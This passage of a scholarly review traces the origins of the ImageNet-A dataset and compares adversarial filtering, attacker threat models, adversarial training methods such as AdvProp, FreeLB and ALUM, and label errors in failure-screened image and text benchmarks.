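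| HellaSwag and WinoGrande | no | yes |
| Sung's thesis | no | yes |
| SWAG | no | no |
| Jia and Liang; Zhao, Dua and Singh | no | no |

When Hendrycks and colleagues added the new references, they also changed their explanation of the dataset's purpose. In 2019, they presented ImageNet-A as a challenge for "both the computer vision and adversarial example research communities". In their 2021 abstract, they wrote that filtering creates "datasets with limited spurious cues", the reason language researchers had given for it since 2018. But in the introduction, they credited the worry about spurious cues to work on image datasets and illustrated it with the cow in the pasture. ImageNet-A already existed by then, so the later references can show how its creators came to describe it but can't show why they built it.

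"Concurrent" fairly describes the filtered datasets in the table, since HellaSwag came out two months before ImageNet-A and WinoGrande in the same month. It would not fairly describe SWAG, which introduced the method eleven months before ImageNet-A and is missing from both lists.

The 2019 version of *Natural Adversarial Examples* uses the phrase "adversarial filtration" once, without a source, and its title is one word shorter than the title of Zhao, Dua and Singh's paper. It could have borrowed either phrase from the text work without credit, but both combine ordinary words in an obvious way, and researchers could easily have arrived at them independently.

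Dan Hendrycks, the lead author, had connections to language research. In 2016 he worked on anomaly detection with Kevin Gimpel, who later co-wrote one of the papers on spurious cues in text that the 2021 version cites. He may therefore have heard of such work before 2019. The earliest firm evidence that he knew Jia and Liang's paper is a 2020 article, reprinted in his dissertation, *Machine Learning Safety* (Hendrycks, 2022). He cites their added sentences as one way to attack a language model, then objects that adversarial examples often have little to do with real-world performance. He credits the objection to Gilmer and colleagues, so in this case an argument made mainly about images influenced a study of text.

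### The argument from real attackers

Gilmer and colleagues published their argument in July 2018, a month before SWAG. It has four steps:

1. An input is adversarial because an attacker supplied it to cause an error. It need not be a slightly altered copy of another input.
2. Real attackers can usually choose or make their own input, as long as it does what they need.
3. Most defence papers assume that the attacker receives a random example and may change it only within a norm bound. This is an unrealistic threat model.
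4. If a model makes mistakes on ordinary inputs, an attacker can simply submit one of those. A known natural error is already an attack.

To support the second step, they sorted attackers by what they are free to submit and looked for a realistic example of each kind.

| What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| Only a change that nobody could detect | No compelling example found |
| Any change that preserves the content | An illegal stream of a boxing match, cropped to evade a copyright filter |
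| Anything that seems genuine | A television advert that secretly commands a voice assistant |
| Anything that carries a certain payload | Spam or malware |
| Anything at all | Whatever will unlock a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

The norm bound is closest to the top row. Gilmer and colleagues found its rules in well over fifty papers, many of which claimed to make systems more secure. In a common scenario, someone subtly alters a stop sign to confuse a self-driving car. Gilmer and colleagues reply that knocking the sign over or putting a bag over it would be easier, and that a car has to cope with fallen and missing signs anyway.

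The fourth step relies on what they call the test set attack, in which the attacker changes nothing and hopes the model gets the image wrong. The usual rules allow this because the original image $x$ belongs to the permitted set $S(x)$. If a model is 95% accurate, it gets one test image in 20 wrong, and an attacker who tries 60 at random has about a 95% chance of finding at least one error. Many of the defences they reviewed increased the error rate on unaltered images, which made the models more vulnerable to this attack.

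Gilmer and colleagues also describe people fooling "Not Hotdog", a phone app that decides whether a picture shows a hot dog. Twitter users had posted pictures that it got wrong, including ones of a granola bar, a traffic cone and a dachshund in a hot-dog costume. They didn't need access to the model's parameters or, apparently, any expertise. Gilmer and colleagues suggest that such pictures could be found by "hard-negative mining from a large set of images from the web". Hendrycks and colleagues later built ImageNet-A in much the same way.

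Hendrycks repeats the argument in his dissertation's chapter on ImageNet-A and adds that researchers had discussed this threat model but not explored it thoroughly "until now". This presents ImageNet-A, a 2019 dataset, as filling a gap in the security literature. No comparable statement links it to SWAG or to Jia and Liang's work.

Text helped shape the argument behind ImageNet-A indirectly, through security research on spam that was already more than a decade old. Gilmer and colleagues use email spam as a leading example of a realistic attack, and they praise a 2006 paper on spammers who misspell suspicious words to get past a filter. They mention Jia and Liang only in a group of papers not motivated by security, and they do not cite Zhao, Dua and Singh.

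### A contest without a norm bound

In September 2018, Brown and colleagues based the rules of a contest on the same view of attackers. A competing model must label each picture as a bird or a bicycle, or abstain. It must correctly classify at least 80% of a set of ordinary pictures, so it cannot win by always abstaining. Attackers can see its code and parameters and may submit any picture that clearly shows a bird or a bicycle. A single confident error defeats the model, and the first model to go undefeated for 90 days wins half of the prize money.

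They list "guess-and-check", or trying inputs that seem likely to fail, as one way to attack, and credit it to Gilmer and colleagues. They cite no research on adversarial text. Hendrycks likens ImageNet-A to an "adversarial photographer", an idea he attributes to their paper. Basart explains that this attacker chooses the camera's viewpoint and is not limited by a norm bound.

However, the contest is much stricter than ImageNet-A about what counts as a clear picture. At least three judges must be certain of the answer, and the bird or bicycle must fill at least half of the image, with no part hidden or cut off. An object that fills half of a picture has to span at least half of both its width and its height. In the background study by Li and colleagues, objects spanned more than half of either dimension in fewer than 30% of ImageNet-A photographs. Most objects in ImageNet-A are therefore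 too small for the contest. The two projects are based on the same assumptions about what an attacker may do, but ImageNet-A also tests whether a model can find a small or partly hidden object.

### The case for keeping the norm bound

Gilmer and colleagues also explain why the norm bound had been useful. Researchers did not have to check the labels of the altered images. Goodfellow and colleagues had meant the bound as a toy problem that was easy to evaluate, and hoped that solutions would work on other problems too. A shared, precise test also made it easier for researchers to compare and build on each other's methods.

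The alternatives require human work. Judges have to inspect every picture submitted to the contest, which limits each team to ten attacks a day. For ImageNet-A, graduate students memorised the classes and spent several months selecting photographs by hand.

But a norm-bounded test is less precise than it seems. Calculating exactly how robust a network is within the bound is NP-hard in general, so no known method can do it efficiently for every large network. Researchers therefore rely on attacks that may miss errors. By mid-2018, follow-up studies had shown that 18 published defences were weaker than their inventors had reported.

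Gilmer and colleagues showed with handwritten digits that success inside the bound also failed to carry over to other attacks. They tested the best defended network of the time, which Mądry and colleagues had trained to withstand changes of up to 0.3 per pixel. An attack that altered only the background, leaving the digit and a narrow border around it untouched, reduced the network's accuracy to 0%. Drawing a line at random across the picture also fooled the network, typically after about six tries, and required no knowledge of how it worked. The altered digits were still easy to read. They were outside the norm bound, so the results do not contradict the original robustness claim, but they show that the defence offers little assurance against an attacker who ignores the bound.

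Ian Goodfellow, a co-author of the paper, disagreed with part of it. The other authors suggest that a model which makes mistakes on a larger share of possible inputs should be easier to attack. Goodfellow replies that security depends more on whether errors are easy to find, repeatable and shared between models. The fast gradient sign method finds errors in a vanishingly small part of the space of images, but an attacker can find them reliably. He recommends weighing a defence by how often attackers are likely to appear. Suppose that a share $p$ of inputs comes from attackers. If a defence lowers ordinary accuracy by $a$ points and raises accuracy under attack by $r$ points, it is worth using when

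$$p\,r>(1-p)\,a,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad p>\frac{a}{a+r}$$

One defence broke even when 7.1% of images were attacks, because it gained about 13 points of accuracy under attack for every point it lost on ordinary images. This calculation assumes that attackers stay within the norm bound. If they can submit any photograph, they may only need one that the model already misclassifies, and the defence's lower accuracy on ordinary images then counts against it with or without an attacker.

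### Hard examples in image research

The method of running a model and keeping its mistakes is older in image research than in the text work. Sung's thesis, which Hendrycks and colleagues credited in 2021, is about detecting objects and patterns in images. A face detector needs examples of things that are not faces, but nobody can collect a representative sample of everything that isn't a face. Sung trained a detector on a small set, ran it on pictures without faces, and collected each place where it wrongly reported one. Sung then added these mistakes to the training set as negative examples and trained the detector again.

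Researchers call this hard-negative mining, or hard example mining when it also covers missed objects. The 2019 paper does not cite Sung, but it cites a 2010 paper on object detection by Felzenszwalb and colleagues that used the same approach. Basart's name for the ImageNet-A photographs comes from this practice but fits them loosely, because a true negative contains no object of the class being sought, while every ImageNet-A photograph shows an object the classifier should recognise.

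More importantly, Sung used the detector's mistakes to improve it, while *Natural Adversarial Examples*, the paper that introduced ImageNet-A, used mistakes only as a test. This difference helps to make sense of an odd claim in the paper's 2021 version, which credits adversarial filtration to Sung but also says that nobody had applied it to collecting image datasets before. The claim is defensible if it means datasets built for testing. Hendrycks's dissertation makes the broader claim that nobody had applied the technique to "image tasks", which is hard to reconcile with Sung's thesis on detecting objects in images.

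Hard example mining explains ImageNet-A's method more simply than borrowing from SWAG does. Both datasets used a model's errors to choose data, but SWAG kept retraining its filter model to choose among generated answers, whereas ImageNet-A used fixed classifiers to search existing photographs. A researcher could have designed ImageNet-A without knowing about SWAG.

### Differences between the filters

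Hendrycks and colleagues say that text filtering removes only the easiest examples, which is accurate for AFLite. They say they kept only the hardest and ignored those of intermediate difficulty.

ImageNet-A and AFLite use different rules for keeping an example, but they don't necessarily differ in how many they keep. About 11% of the pictures downloaded for ImageNet-A's dragonfly class passed the ResNet-50 filter, and the strictest version of AFLite kept about 17% of SNLI. Later steps made ImageNet-A far more selective, but not all of them were meant to make the dataset harder.

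The contrast is too simple as a description of language research in general. In 2018, Gururangan and colleagues had already built a "hard" subset of SNLI from examples that a classifier got wrong, though the classifier was given only the hypothesis, one of the two sentences in each example. The test sets of Adversarial NLI, released a few months after ImageNet-A, followed an equally strict rule and included only human-written examples that a model had misclassified.

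The other stated difference concerns transfer. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, filtered text does not reliably fool other models, even weaker ones, so they were unsure whether filtered images would. As evidence, they cite a 2019 paper by Bisk and colleagues that introduced PIQA, a set of two-choice questions about everyday physical tasks, and report that BERT's errors on these questions did not reliably transfer to GPT-1, a weaker language model. Basart makes the same point specifically about AFLite.

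This does not hold for all text datasets. HellaSwag, filtered with BERT, was even harder for weaker models, and filtering SNLI with ESIM made the dataset harder for RoBERTa, a much stronger model. How well the difficulty transfers to other models evidently depends on the dataset and the filter.

The number of possible answers also makes scores difficult to compare. Guessing gives 50% accuracy on PIQA's two-choice questions but 0.5% on ImageNet-A's 200 classes. Even if a filter removed everything another model could use to answer PIQA, that model would still get about half the questions right, whereas a similar loss on ImageNet-A could lower accuracy almost to zero. Low scores are therefore easier to produce on ImageNet-A, and a fair comparison would measure how far each model remains above guessing.

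The strength of the claim also depends on what counts as transfer. Basart requires an unseen model to do about as badly as the model that filtered the data. On ImageNet-A, AlexNet and DenseNet-121 meet that standard. The transformer DeiT-base does not, though it still fails on most of the photographs. The text datasets show roughly the same mix of strong and partial transfer.

### Where there is evidence of influence

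Text research clearly influenced three later image projects: Adversarial VQA, AdVQA and the use of AFLite on ImageNet. In each, the researchers adopted a specific procedure and credited its source. All three came after ImageNet-A, and two involve answering questions about photographs, not just classifying images.

The closest thing to an account of ImageNet-A's origin is in the acknowledgments of the 2019 version of its paper, where Hendrycks and colleagues thank Ludwig Schmidt for his "initial suggestion" to collect natural instances of common corruptions. The term "common corruptions" refers to earlier image research. Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich had built ImageNet-C, which applies 75 artificial corruptions, such as noise, blur and fog, to ordinary ImageNet pictures. Schmidt had worked on adversarial training with Mądry and colleagues, and on a new ImageNet test set that the 2019 paper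 cites.

ImageNet-A contains some foggy and out-of-focus photographs, but they are a minority. At some point the project moved from collecting natural corruptions to collecting any images that fooled ResNet-50. The acknowledgment does not explain that change. Gilmer and colleagues' argument plausibly prompted it, since they had proposed searching the web for errors and the 2019 version cites them. This is an inference from dates and citations. Any influence from the text work would also have to be inferred this way, but the evidence for it is much weaker.

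The lack of citations doesn't rule out an influence from text research. Researchers also pick up ideas from talks and conversations, and Hendrycks, given his connections, probably knew some of the language work. An early draft or a message discussing SWAG could change the conclusion. On the published evidence, though, "inspired by" is justified for Adversarial VQA but too strong for ImageNet-A. "Parallel", the word ImageNet-A's creators chose in 2020, better describes how building the dataset related to the text work. Text research had a clearer effect on the 2021 version of the paper, where they used it to explain why a test made from a model's mistakes was worth having.

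## Whether training against small perturbations helps on natural examples

Gilmer and colleagues criticised defences that handle only small changes to an image, but such a defence could still help outside its norm bound. For example, adversarial training that makes a model robust to small perturbations might also make it fail less often on natural adversarial examples.

The definitions don't determine whether training against small perturbations helps on natural examples. Robustness within the norm bound covers only slightly altered copies of correctly classified images, and an ImageNet-A photograph normally isn't one. Robustness can also preserve an error. If a network labels the candle a jack-o'-lantern, making its answers more stable will probably lead it to give slightly altered versions of the photograph the same wrong label.

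Adversarial training changes parameters that the network uses for every picture, so it could help or hurt on natural examples. It could help by discouraging reliance on fine texture, which small perturbations easily disrupt. That reliance seems to cause some ImageNet-A errors. It is less likely to discourage reliance on backgrounds, because changing each pixel value by 8/255 cannot hide the snow around a shovel. Adversarial training also often lowers accuracy on ordinary images, which would tend to hurt accuracy on difficult photographs too.

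### Adversarially trained ResNets

In the 2019 version of their paper, Hendrycks and colleagues trained ResNeXt-50, a close relative of the network used to select their photographs, on ordinary pictures of the 200 ImageNet-A classes. They compared training on unaltered pictures with training on pictures altered by random noise, by a fast gradient sign method attack, or by a ten-step projected gradient descent attack. They drew the limit on each perturbation at random, up to 8/255, so that the network would learn to handle changes of various sizes.

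The network trained on unaltered pictures scored 1.31% on ImageNet-A. Stronger perturbations in training gave higher scores, but the gains were slight. Accuracy on ordinary pictures of the same classes fell from 89.22% to 88.93% with random noise, 83.95% with the single-step attack and 81.88% with the ten-step attack. The network trained with the ten-step attack therefore made about two-thirds more errors on ordinary pictures than the one trained without perturbations. By Goodfellow's break-even rule, even a gain of one full point on ImageNet-A would justify that loss only if pictures like those in ImageNet-A made up more than 88% of all inputs.

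The 2021 version compares a standard ResNet-50 with one that another group adversarially trained, and with several models whose training or network was changed in other ways.

| Training or network | Accuracy on ImageNet-A |
|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 2.17% |
| Adversarial training | 1.68% |
| Pretraining on pictures of scenes (Places365) | 1.56% |
| Adding pictures with textures from paintings | 2.30% |
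| AugMix: blending altered copies of a picture | 3.8% |
| Cutout: hiding random regions | 4.4% |
| Mixup: blending two pictures and their labels | 6.6% |
| CutMix: pasting part of one picture into another | 7.3% |
| Pretraining on ImageNet-21K | 11.41% |
| Res2Net-152, a deeper network with different building blocks | 22.4% |

The adversarially trained network classified about 37 fewer of the 7,500 photographs correctly than the standard one. The difference is too small to show that adversarial training does harm, especially since the 2019 experiment found a slight gain. Both results are evidence against a large benefit. The low starting score doesn't explain the lack of a large benefit, because CutMix more than tripled the same network's score.

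More data and a different architecture helped much more. Using ImageNet-21K, which has about 14 million labelled pictures, roughly ten times as many as the usual training set, added 9.24 points. Replacing ResNet-50's building blocks with those of Res2Net-50 added even more, 12.42 points. Extra depth explains only part of Res2Net-152's score, because an ordinary ResNet of the same depth reached 6.05%. Squeeze-and-excitation, a smaller architectural change that lets a network reweight its internal features for each picture, raised ResNet-50 to 6.17%.

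The vision transformer DeiT-base scored higher still, at 28.2%, but its training included Mixup and other strong data augmentation. Mixup alone had raised ResNet-50's score by more than four points, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the transformer design.

Training an image classifier on natural adversarial examples themselves did not help either. Hendrycks and colleagues trained the ordinary ResNet-50 further on 80% of ImageNet-A and tested it on the rest. It still classified fewer than 2% of the test photographs correctly, and the correct label was among its top five answers for fewer than 5%. In language inference, by contrast, adding Adversarial NLI examples to the training data greatly improved scores on new ones.

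The amount of data may explain part of this contrast. The photographs provided about 30 training examples per class, while Adversarial NLI has more than 160,000 examples for three labels. ImageNet-A also limits how often each confusion can appear, so learning to avoid one mistake may have helped little with the others. Some of the improvement on Adversarial NLI may come from learning the writers' habits, since a model given only the hypotheses did almost as well on the later rounds as one also given the premises.

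### Perturbed pictures as extra training data

The strongest evidence for a benefit comes from Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*. Their method, AdvProp, uses perturbed pictures alongside the originals instead of replacing them:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[L(\theta,x,y)+\max_{x'\in S(x)}L(\theta,x',y)\Big]$$

Xie and colleagues thought that earlier attempts to train on a mix of perturbed and ordinary pictures had failed because of batch normalisation, which rescales a network's internal values using their mean and variance across the current batch. The two kinds of picture produce different values, so a mean and variance computed over both suit neither kind.

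AdvProp uses two sets of normalisation layers, a main set for the original images and an auxiliary set for perturbed copies. Both kinds of image share all other layers. For each training batch, AdvProp makes a perturbed copy of every image, runs the originals and copies through the network, adds the two losses and updates the weights. At test time, the network uses only the main set.

Xie and colleagues tested AdvProp on EfficientNets, a family of image networks from the small B0 to the large B7. On the two largest, they also tried mixing clean and adversarial images without separate normalisation.

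| Accuracy on ImageNet-A | Ordinary training | Mixed, shared normalisation | AdvProp |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B0 | 6.7% | – | 7.1% |
| EfficientNet-B3 | 17.9% | – | 18.0% |
| EfficientNet-B5 | 29.4% | – | 34.4% |
| EfficientNet-B6 | 34.5% | 37.0% | 40.6% |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 37.7% | 40.4% | 44.7% |

AdvProp raised B7's accuracy on the natural examples by 7.0 points, or about 525 photographs, and its ordinary accuracy from 84.5% to 85.2%. EfficientNets were not used to select the photographs, so the gain is unlikely to come only from avoiding mistakes specific to the filter networks. Training against small perturbations can therefore help on natural examples, at least in large networks.

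This is compatible with the earlier results because the training differed. When Xie and colleagues trained EfficientNet-B3 only on perturbed pictures, its accuracy on unperturbed ones fell from 81.7% to 78.2%. Mixing in the originals with shared normalisation lowered ResNet-50's accuracy on unperturbed pictures by 3.2 points, while AdvProp raised it by 0.4. Hendrycks and colleagues had tested ResNet-type networks with ordinary adversarial training, a combination that also did badly in Xie and colleagues' experiments.

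The AdvProp results do not show that robustness within the norm bound causes the improvement. Xie and colleagues measured accuracy on unattacked images, and the final network uses the normalisation layers meant for unperturbed images, so it may not be very robust to attack. They describe the method as a form of data augmentation, which would mean that the perturbed copies help by adding varied examples, much as CutMix's composite images do.

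The extra computation may also contribute to AdvProp's gains. With a five-step attack, each batch takes five passes to build the perturbed copies, one to train on them and one to train on the originals, or about seven times the usual work. *Fast AdvProp* (2022) reports that AdvProp performed much worse when the number of training rounds was cut to bring its computation down to that of ordinary training. This does not show that ordinary training would have gained as much from the extra computation, but the methods compared in the table did not use equal amounts of it.

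Scale had a much larger effect than AdvProp. Going from EfficientNet-B0 to B7 with ordinary training added 31.0 points. Some of that gain may come from input size, since larger EfficientNets take larger images, and doubling the input size more than tripled ResNet-50's accuracy on the smaller objects in ImageNet-A.

### CLIP and newer image models

Later models learned from captioned pictures, often taken from the web. One of them, CLIP, can classify a photograph without training on a fixed list of labels, by finding the best match among phrases such as "a photo of a candle". Other researchers have made "robust" versions of CLIP by further training its image network on perturbed pictures.

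In an April 2026 audit of 22 vision-language models, Jia and colleagues compared standard and robust CLIP on natural adversarial examples. The robust versions scored 34.17% on ImageNet-A and 31.6% on photographs of objects with a misleading word attached, such as a handwritten label naming something else. Both scores were lower than standard CLIP's. Jia and colleagues conclude that adversarial fine-tuning against synthetic perturbations does not generalise well to natural ones and can make a model more vulnerable to them.

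The audit tested three standard CLIP models and six robust ones, so differences in size or design could explain part of the gap. Lower general accuracy might also explain some of it. Jia and colleagues write that the models have comparable scores on ordinary ImageNet pictures, but also that the robust versions often do worse on standard tests.

SigLIP2 did best overall in the audit. On cluttered ImageNet-A photographs, its heatmaps were concentrated on the main object, while those of CLIP and robust CLIP were scattered across the picture. Jia and colleagues tentatively credit more varied or better-targeted training data. But SigLIP2 is also trained with a different loss from CLIP, so their comparison cannot separate the effect of the data from that of the loss.

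Even the robust CLIP models scored about 20 times as high as the adversarially trained ResNet-50. They had trained on far more varied images before the adversarial training began, which evidently mattered much more than any harm from training on perturbations.

By 2021, one classifier with much extra training data had reached 83.7% on ImageNet-A. *Perception Encoder* (2025) reports an average of 86.6 on ImageNet robustness tests for a Meta model that had no training specific to those tests. That average covers several datasets, so it is not directly comparable to the 83.7%. The paper attributes the result to large-scale training on images and captions, refined with video data, and does not mention training against perturbations.

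In controlled comparisons, training against small perturbations changed ImageNet-A scores by between about −0.5 and +7 points, while more data, larger networks and better architectures each added roughly 9 to 31 points. However, no single experiment divides the overall rise in scores among its causes.

### Perturbing word vectors

Although a norm bound is of little use on words themselves, language researchers can apply one to word vectors. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *FreeLB*, write a sentence's word vectors as a matrix $X$ and add a small matrix of changes $\delta$:

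$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(X,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_F\le\varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(X+\delta),y\big)\Big]$$

The norm here is the Euclidean length of all the changes together. An altered vector usually matches no word, so the result can't be read as a sentence. Zhu and colleagues accept this because they want to train a better model, not produce usable adversarial text.

FreeLB perturbs each sentence in several steps to increase the loss. The calculation for each step also gives an adjustment to the model's parameters, and FreeLB averages these adjustments and applies the result at the end. In effect, the model trains on several perturbed versions of each sentence with little more computation than it takes to find the worst one.

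*SMART* (2019) and ALUM, the method of Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Training for Large Neural Language Models*, keep the ordinary loss and add a penalty:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[l\big(f_\theta(x),y\big)+\alpha\max_{\delta} l\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),f_\theta(x)\big)\Big]$$

Here $x$ stands for the word vectors and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the penalty. The second term compares the model's predictions before and after the change, without using the correct label. It therefore rewards a consistent prediction even when that prediction is wrong, and only the first term pushes the model towards the correct one. SMART also limits how far each update can move the model. ALUM can apply the penalty during pretraining, when the model learns to fill in missing words, as well as during training on a particular task.

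### The effect on Adversarial NLI

*InfoBERT* (2020) compares these methods on Adversarial NLI. The scores below are for RoBERTa-Large. The first two models were trained only on SNLI and MultiNLI, while the others were also trained on Adversarial NLI and a fact-checking dataset.

| Test accuracy | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without Adversarial NLI in training | 49.2 | 27.6 | 24.8 | 33.2 |
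| The same, with FreeLB | 48.1 | 30.4 | 26.3 | 34.4 |
| With Adversarial NLI in training | 73.8 | 48.9 | 44.4 | 55.0 |
| The same, with FreeLB | 73.3 | 50.5 | 46.8 | 56.2 |
| The same, with SMART | 72.4 | 49.8 | 50.3 | 57.1 |
| The same, with ALUM | 72.3 | 52.1 | 48.4 | 57.0 |

The overall score of 55.0 for that model replaces the 53.7 given in published comparisons. It is the average of the model's scores on the three rounds, weighted by the 1,000, 1,000 and 1,200 examples they contain. The same calculation reproduces the other overall scores in the table to within 0.1 points. With this correction, the gains are 1.2 points for FreeLB, 2.1 for SMART and 2.0 for ALUM, compared with about 22 points from the additional training data.

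Liu and colleagues claim a much larger gain of 7.3 points for ALUM. They subtract the ordinary model's score on part of the test set (49.7) from ALUM's score on the whole set. That part is harder because it contains only examples by writers who contributed nothing to the training data.

Differences of one or two points on this test could easily be chance. With 3,200 examples, a score near 55% has a standard error of about 0.9 points. Two research groups each trained an ordinary RoBERTa model on SNLI and MultiNLI, and their models scored 31.1% and 33.2%, a larger gap than the one between the scores with and without FreeLB. On the separate development set, the model trained with FreeLB scored 55.3% and the ordinary one 55.5%, although SMART and ALUM were still ahead at 57.1% and 57.7%.

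The gains also appear mainly on examples written to fool the same type of model as the one being trained. All three methods scored slightly below ordinary RoBERTa on round 1, which was written to fool BERT, and above it on the rounds written to fool RoBERTa. When *InfoBERT* applied FreeLB to BERT, with Adversarial NLI in the training data, the largest gain was on round 1. Selecting examples because they fooled a particular model would produce this pattern, since another model of the same type may do better simply by making different mistakes.

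Automatic word swaps show the same effect more clearly. *InfoBERT* tested models on SNLI examples that TextFooler had altered to fool ordinary RoBERTa or BERT. FreeLB raised RoBERTa's score from 19.4% to 41.2% on the examples aimed at RoBERTa, but only from 56.6% to 60.4% on those aimed at BERT. The 3.8-point gain is the better estimate of how much FreeLB helps in general. Wrong labels may affect even that figure, since Morris and colleagues found that TextFooler often changes the meaning of a text.

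In the best-controlled comparison, Liu and colleagues trained a smaller BERT with ALUM in the second half of pretraining and compared it with an ordinary BERT trained for about as long. The ALUM model scored higher on Adversarial NLI (50.1% versus 47.8%), on HellaSwag's development set (44.0% versus 40.3%), and when Jia and Liang's AddSent added a distracting sentence (60.4 versus 56.2). An extra sentence changes the input far more than ALUM's tiny perturbations do, so some benefit clearly extended beyond the norm bound. The HellaSwag result may again partly reflect selection, because a version of BERT had filtered the dataset's wrong endings.

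The benefit may come more from steadier training than from resistance to attack. *SMART* reports a gain of 5.0 points when RoBERTa trained on Adversarial NLI alone, more than twice the gain with the larger mixture of datasets. This fits the idea that the penalty mainly prevents overfitting to a limited dataset. *InfoBERT*'s own method limits how much information the model keeps about each word and aligns the model's summary of the sentence with the words it identifies as most stable. Without training on perturbed vectors, that method reached 57.3%, about the same as SMART and ALUM, though it uses one attack gradient to choose the stable words.

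*HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) also suggests that other methods can replace perturbations. It describes an entry in a competition on separating the logic of an argument from its content. FreeLB gave the same ranking score, 57.53, as a penalty on inconsistent predictions that takes less computation. The team dropped FreeLB when it moved to a larger model because of the extra training time.

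### Why perturbations cost less in text

In both language and image research, training against small perturbations has helped much less with natural adversarial examples than better data has. Its effect on ordinary accuracy differs between the two fields. For image classifiers, Zhu and colleagues cite losses of up to 10 points on CIFAR-10 and 15 on ImageNet. For language models, their own method slightly raised average scores on GLUE, a collection of nine language tasks, from 88.5 to 88.8 for RoBERTa and from 78.3 to 79.4 for BERT.

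Liu and colleagues suggest two explanations, both untested. Altered word vectors may stay closer to realistic text than altered pixels do to realistic images. Adversarial training on unlabelled text may also avoid a conflict that arises when a model learns only from labelled examples. The second explanation can't fully explain the benefit, because FreeLB improved ordinary scores when Zhu and colleagues used it only in the final, labelled stage of training. Ordinary pretraining isn't enough to prevent a drop in accuracy either, since CLIP was pretrained extensively and its adversarially fine-tuned versions still did worse on ImageNet-A.

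The size of the perturbations probably matters as well. In pretraining, ALUM limits the change to each number in a word vector to 0.00001, almost certainly too little to reach the vector of another word. The image experiments allowed changes that looked small but were large enough to fool an ordinary network almost every time. Xie and colleagues found that the better limit for images depended on the size of the network. The small EfficientNet-B0 had an accuracy of 77.6% on ordinary images when AdvProp could change each pixel value by at most 1 on a scale of 0 to 255, and 77.1% when the limit was 4. The large B7 did slightly better with the higher limit. Part of the apparent difference between images and text may therefore come from the strength of the perturbations and the size of the networks.

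## Telling a hard example from a wrong label

Scores on natural adversarial examples are valid only if the labels are correct. If a photograph of a lynx is labelled "red fox", every model that recognises the lynx is marked wrong. A dataset built from images that models get wrong may therefore include mislabelled images as well as hard ones.

Norm-bounded examples largely avoid this problem because each one inherits its label from an original image. If that label is wrong, a good model is usually marked wrong on the unaltered image too, so the error adds little to the gap between ordinary accuracy and accuracy under attack. The same is true of Jia and Liang's added sentences. A photograph that someone picked from the web because a model failed on it has no original to compare it with.

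### How a failure screen collects wrong labels

*Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) measured the effect on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, which people have relabelled twice. In the main relabelling, ReImageNet, annotators drew a box around every noticeable object. Guo counts an original label as wrong if no box contains an object of that class, which makes 11.1% of the labels wrong. Guo then ran 103 public classifiers on the images and used 66 of them, all trained on ImageNet labels, as filter models. All 66 got the same 1,892 images wrong. Of those with a clear annotation, 61% had a wrong label.

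Let $\pi$ be the share of wrong labels in the whole set, $f$ the share of all images that survive the screen, and $c$ the share of mislabelled images that survive. The share of wrong labels among the survivors is then

$$\theta=\frac{\pi c}{f}$$

Out of $N$ images, $\pi N$ have a wrong label and $\pi cN$ of those pass the screen, while $fN$ images pass in total. The share of passing images with a wrong label is therefore $\theta = \pi c/f$. With $\pi$ = 11.1%, $f$ = 3.8% and $\theta$ = 61%, $c$ is 0.61 × 0.038 / 0.111, or about 21%. The same calculation for correctly labelled images gives 0.39 × 0.038 / 0.889, or about 1.7%, so a mislabelled image was about 12 times as likely to pass as a correctly labelled one.

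A further 26% of the survivors had a correct label but showed several labelled objects, so a model could be marked wrong for naming another object that was really there. Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* that this kind of scoring explains much of the 11 to 14 points that classifiers lose on ImageNetV2, a newer test set built to match ImageNet's. Only 11% of Guo's survivors were correctly labelled pictures of one object that no model could name, which is what the builder of a hard test hopes to find.

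The share of wrong labels rises as a screen gets stricter. Guo found that $c$ is roughly proportional to a power of $f$, which gives

$$\theta\approx\pi e^{a}f^{\beta-1}$$

with $a$ = 0.26 and $\beta$ = 0.53 across 462 screens. Each time the number of survivors halves, the error rate among them grows by a factor of about $2^{0.47}$, or 1.4. It matters much less whether the builder made the screen stricter by adding models or by giving each model more views of the picture.

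Guo also applied the selection rules of three published datasets to the validation images. ImageNet-D kept computer-generated pictures that four models failed on. ImageNet-Hard kept pictures that CLIP could not classify in any of 324 zoomed crops. The predictions below use a separate fit of the curve for each way of tightening a screen.

| Screen on ImageNet validation images | Images let through | Wrong labels among them | Predicted |
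|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 11.1% | – |
| One ResNet-50 fails | 23.5% | 27.6% | – |
| All 66 classifiers fail | 3.8% | 61% | – |
| ImageNet-D's rule | 10.8% | 41.4% | 41.5% |
| ImageNet-Hard's rule | 3.3% | 53.6% | 47.3% |
| ImageNet-A's rule, 200 possible answers | 2.3% | 24.1% | 60.4% |
| ImageNet-A's rule, 1,000 possible answers | 6.9% | 28.1% | 32.1% |

The curve also predicted the share of wrong labels for screens built from 36 other classifiers, with an average error of 2.4 percentage points. It was less accurate on the new images in ImageNetV2, where it predicted that 46% of the images missed by all 66 classifiers would have wrong labels, but human relabelling found 67%. The curve is therefore a rule of thumb that can underestimate the share of wrong labels for the strictest screens.

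The exact error rates also depend on who did the relabelling. ReImageNet and the other relabelling, ReaL, agree on whether a label is right for only 86% of images. By ReaL's standard, 15.7% of all labels are wrong, compared with 69% of the labels on images that every classifier missed. The error rate is much higher on those images under both relabellings.

More accurate filter models collect a larger share of mislabelled images. Wrong labels accounted for 18% of the mistakes made by AlexNet, a network from 2012, and 42% of those made by the most accurate of the 66 classifiers. A perfect classifier would "fail" only on mislabelled images, so a screen built on it would collect nothing else. Guo also ranked the images by the classifiers' average confidence in the given label, a common way to look for label errors. Of the lowest-ranked images, Guo took as many as had survived all 66 classifiers,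 and 58% of them had wrong labels. A strict failure screen is thus about as good at finding label errors as a method designed to find them.

### ImageNet-Hard and ImageNet-A

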